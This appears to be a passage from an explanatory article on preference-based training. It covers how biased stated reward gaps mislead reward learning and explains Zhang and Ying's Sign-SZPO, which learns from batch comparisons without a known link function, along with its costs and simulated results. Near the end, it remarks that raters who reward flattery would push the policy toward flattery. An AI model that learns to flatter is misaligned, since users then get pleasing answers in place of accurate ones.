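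Other biases could distort the gaps themselves. People might overstate small improvements, for instance because they feel any improvement deserves at least a small payment. Suppose they state the square root of the true gap, and there is a third prompt on which A leads by 0.05. B is still the better model, because its lead of 0.40 on the second prompt exceeds A's combined lead of 0.35 on the other two. But the stated amounts are 0.63 for B and 0.55 + 0.22 = 0.77 for A, so A appears better.

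Some errors are harmless. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models in the same way exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for every prompt x and answer y, where a is positive and the same for all prompts. If everyone doubles the amounts they state, only a changes. A shift b(x) that affects all answers to a prompt equally cancels as well, just as it does when Lee and colleagues fit differences between ratings. A stretch that varies between prompts doesn't cancel. If people would pay twice as much for the same improvement on a prompt about health, the learner gives that prompt twice its proper weight.

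A similar problem arises if the stretch varies between annotators. Suppose one person states twice as much as another for the same improvement. If that person judges the first prompt and the other judges the second, the amounts are 0.60 and 0.40, and A wins. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which corrects this only if the sizes of the improvements varied about as much for each person. No two annotators judged the same pair in the training data, so we can't tell from those data whether the correction worked. On a small separate set, annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

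It is unclear how biased the stated amounts are. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual payments did not differ much. They also report that CDPO predicted new stated amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO, but a learner trained on biased amounts would also predict other amounts with the same bias well. Their first experiment comes closer to testing for bias because it compares the amounts with people's overall choice between two models. But the same annotators stated the amounts and made the choices, so they may have made the same errors in both.

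### Learning only which policy is better

A developer can avoid measuring gaps by having people compare whole models. In the example, someone who saw both models' answers to both prompts and judged the total correctly would choose B. The developer wouldn't need to know how the size of B's advantage affects how often people choose it.

Zhang and Ying turn this idea into a training method. They first described it in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (2025), where they pointed out that almost all algorithms for learning from preferences assume a known link. The current version, in *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026), covers tasks with many steps as well as the one-step problems discussed so far. People compare batches of runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. For a chatbot that answers single prompts, a run is one prompt and one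 answer.

Zhang and Ying replace the logistic function with any link σ that meets these conditions:

- A larger gap in average reward always makes people more likely to choose the better batch.
- People choose between equally good batches at random, and swapping the two batches only swaps their chances.
- The link is smooth and has a positive slope at zero, so small gaps have some effect on choices.

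The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Take the policy's current parameters θ and add a small random change, μv, where v is a random direction and μ sets the distance.
2. Generate N pairs of batches, each with D runs from the current policy in one batch and D runs from the changed policy in the other.
3. Ask people which batch in each pair is better.
4. Take a majority vote over the N answers.
5. Move the parameters along v if the changed policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

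For a small change, the gain in average reward is roughly μ times the slope of the reward in direction v, so the vote shows whether v points uphill. A single step is crude, but over many random directions the steps point uphill on average. The method never converts a vote share into a reward gap, so it doesn't require knowing the link.

### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee concerns the gradient, which shows how steeply the average reward rises as the parameters change. After T steps, the expected length of the gradient at a randomly chosen step is at most of the order

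√d × ( √(H/T) + 1/(s N^(1/4)) + √H / D^(1/4) )

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, H is the length of a run, and s is the slope of the link at zero or 1, whichever is smaller. For the BTL model, s is 1/4. A short gradient means that no small change would improve the policy much. It doesn't mean that the policy is close to the best one, so this is a weaker guarantee than a bound on suboptimality.

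Halving the bound takes 4 times as many steps, 16 times as many comparisons per step and batches 16 times as large, for a total of 64 times as many comparisons and 1,024 times as many runs. If the number of parameters doubles, the same bound takes 8 times as many comparisons and 32 times as many runs. This makes the method impractical for a language model with billions of parameters, though Zhang and Ying argue that fine-tuning often needs to adjust far fewer dimensions. The method also needs new judgements at every step, so it can't learn from a fixed dataset.

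The batches have to be large because a better policy can lose most comparisons of single runs. In an example from Zhang and Ying's appendix, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing. Its average reward is 1 + ε, so it is the better policy. But if ε = 0.1 and judges always pick the run with the higher reward, it wins only 28% of comparisons, and a majority vote of many judges would almost certainly reject it.

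Judges who follow the BTL model would also reject the better policy at ε = 0.1, since they favour it only when ε is above 0.277. For judges who make no mistakes, the threshold is 0.375. If the chance of choosing a run rises linearly with the gap, the problem disappears, because the average vote then depends only on the average gap. Larger batches help in every case. With ε = 0.1 and error-free judges, the better policy wins about 51% of comparisons between batches of 5 runs and about 69% between batches of 100. But few people could accurately judge the average quality of a hundred answers, and Zhang and Ying expect people to do better with small batches.

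Sign-SZPO was tested on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 101 simulated judges and one pair of runs per step. The judges' choices followed either a logistic or a linear link. The table shows the final average rewards for Sign-SZPO and for two methods that always assume a logistic link.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
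| Zhang and Ying's earlier method (ZPG) | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Reward model and standard training | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO lost little when the link changed, while ZPG lost more. A wrong link can't fully explain this, because the linear judges were also 20% to 33% less sensitive to small gaps. The reward model did badly even with the right link, so a wrong link wasn't the main cause. *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) also finds, in separate simulations, that assuming a logistic link helps when the true link is close to logistic, but helps less as the true link moves away from it.

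### Which biases the method tolerates

Sign-SZPO tolerates any error in how people turn a gap in average reward into a choice, as long as the link between the two meets the conditions. The developer doesn't need to know τ or whether the noise is logistic or normal. Raters can also have different links if pairs are assigned to them at random, because an average of links that meet the conditions also meets them.

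A preference for whichever batch people see second breaks the rule that equally good batches are equally likely to win. The developer can fix this by randomising the order in which the batches appear. A bias that reverses the ranking of better and worse batches is more serious, because if raters reward flattery, the majority vote pushes the policy towards flattery.

The effect of an order-preserving bias depends on when it enters the judgement. Suppose people compare large batches of answers from models A and B, and each batch contains both prompts equally often. If they accurately judge each batch's average and then square it, they compare 0.25 with 0.30 and favour B. If they square their impression of each answer before averaging, they compare 0.41 with 0.305 and favour A. Zhang and Ying's model assumes that judgements depend on the average true reward. Their experiments used only simulated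 judges, so they don't show whether people apply the bias before or after averaging.
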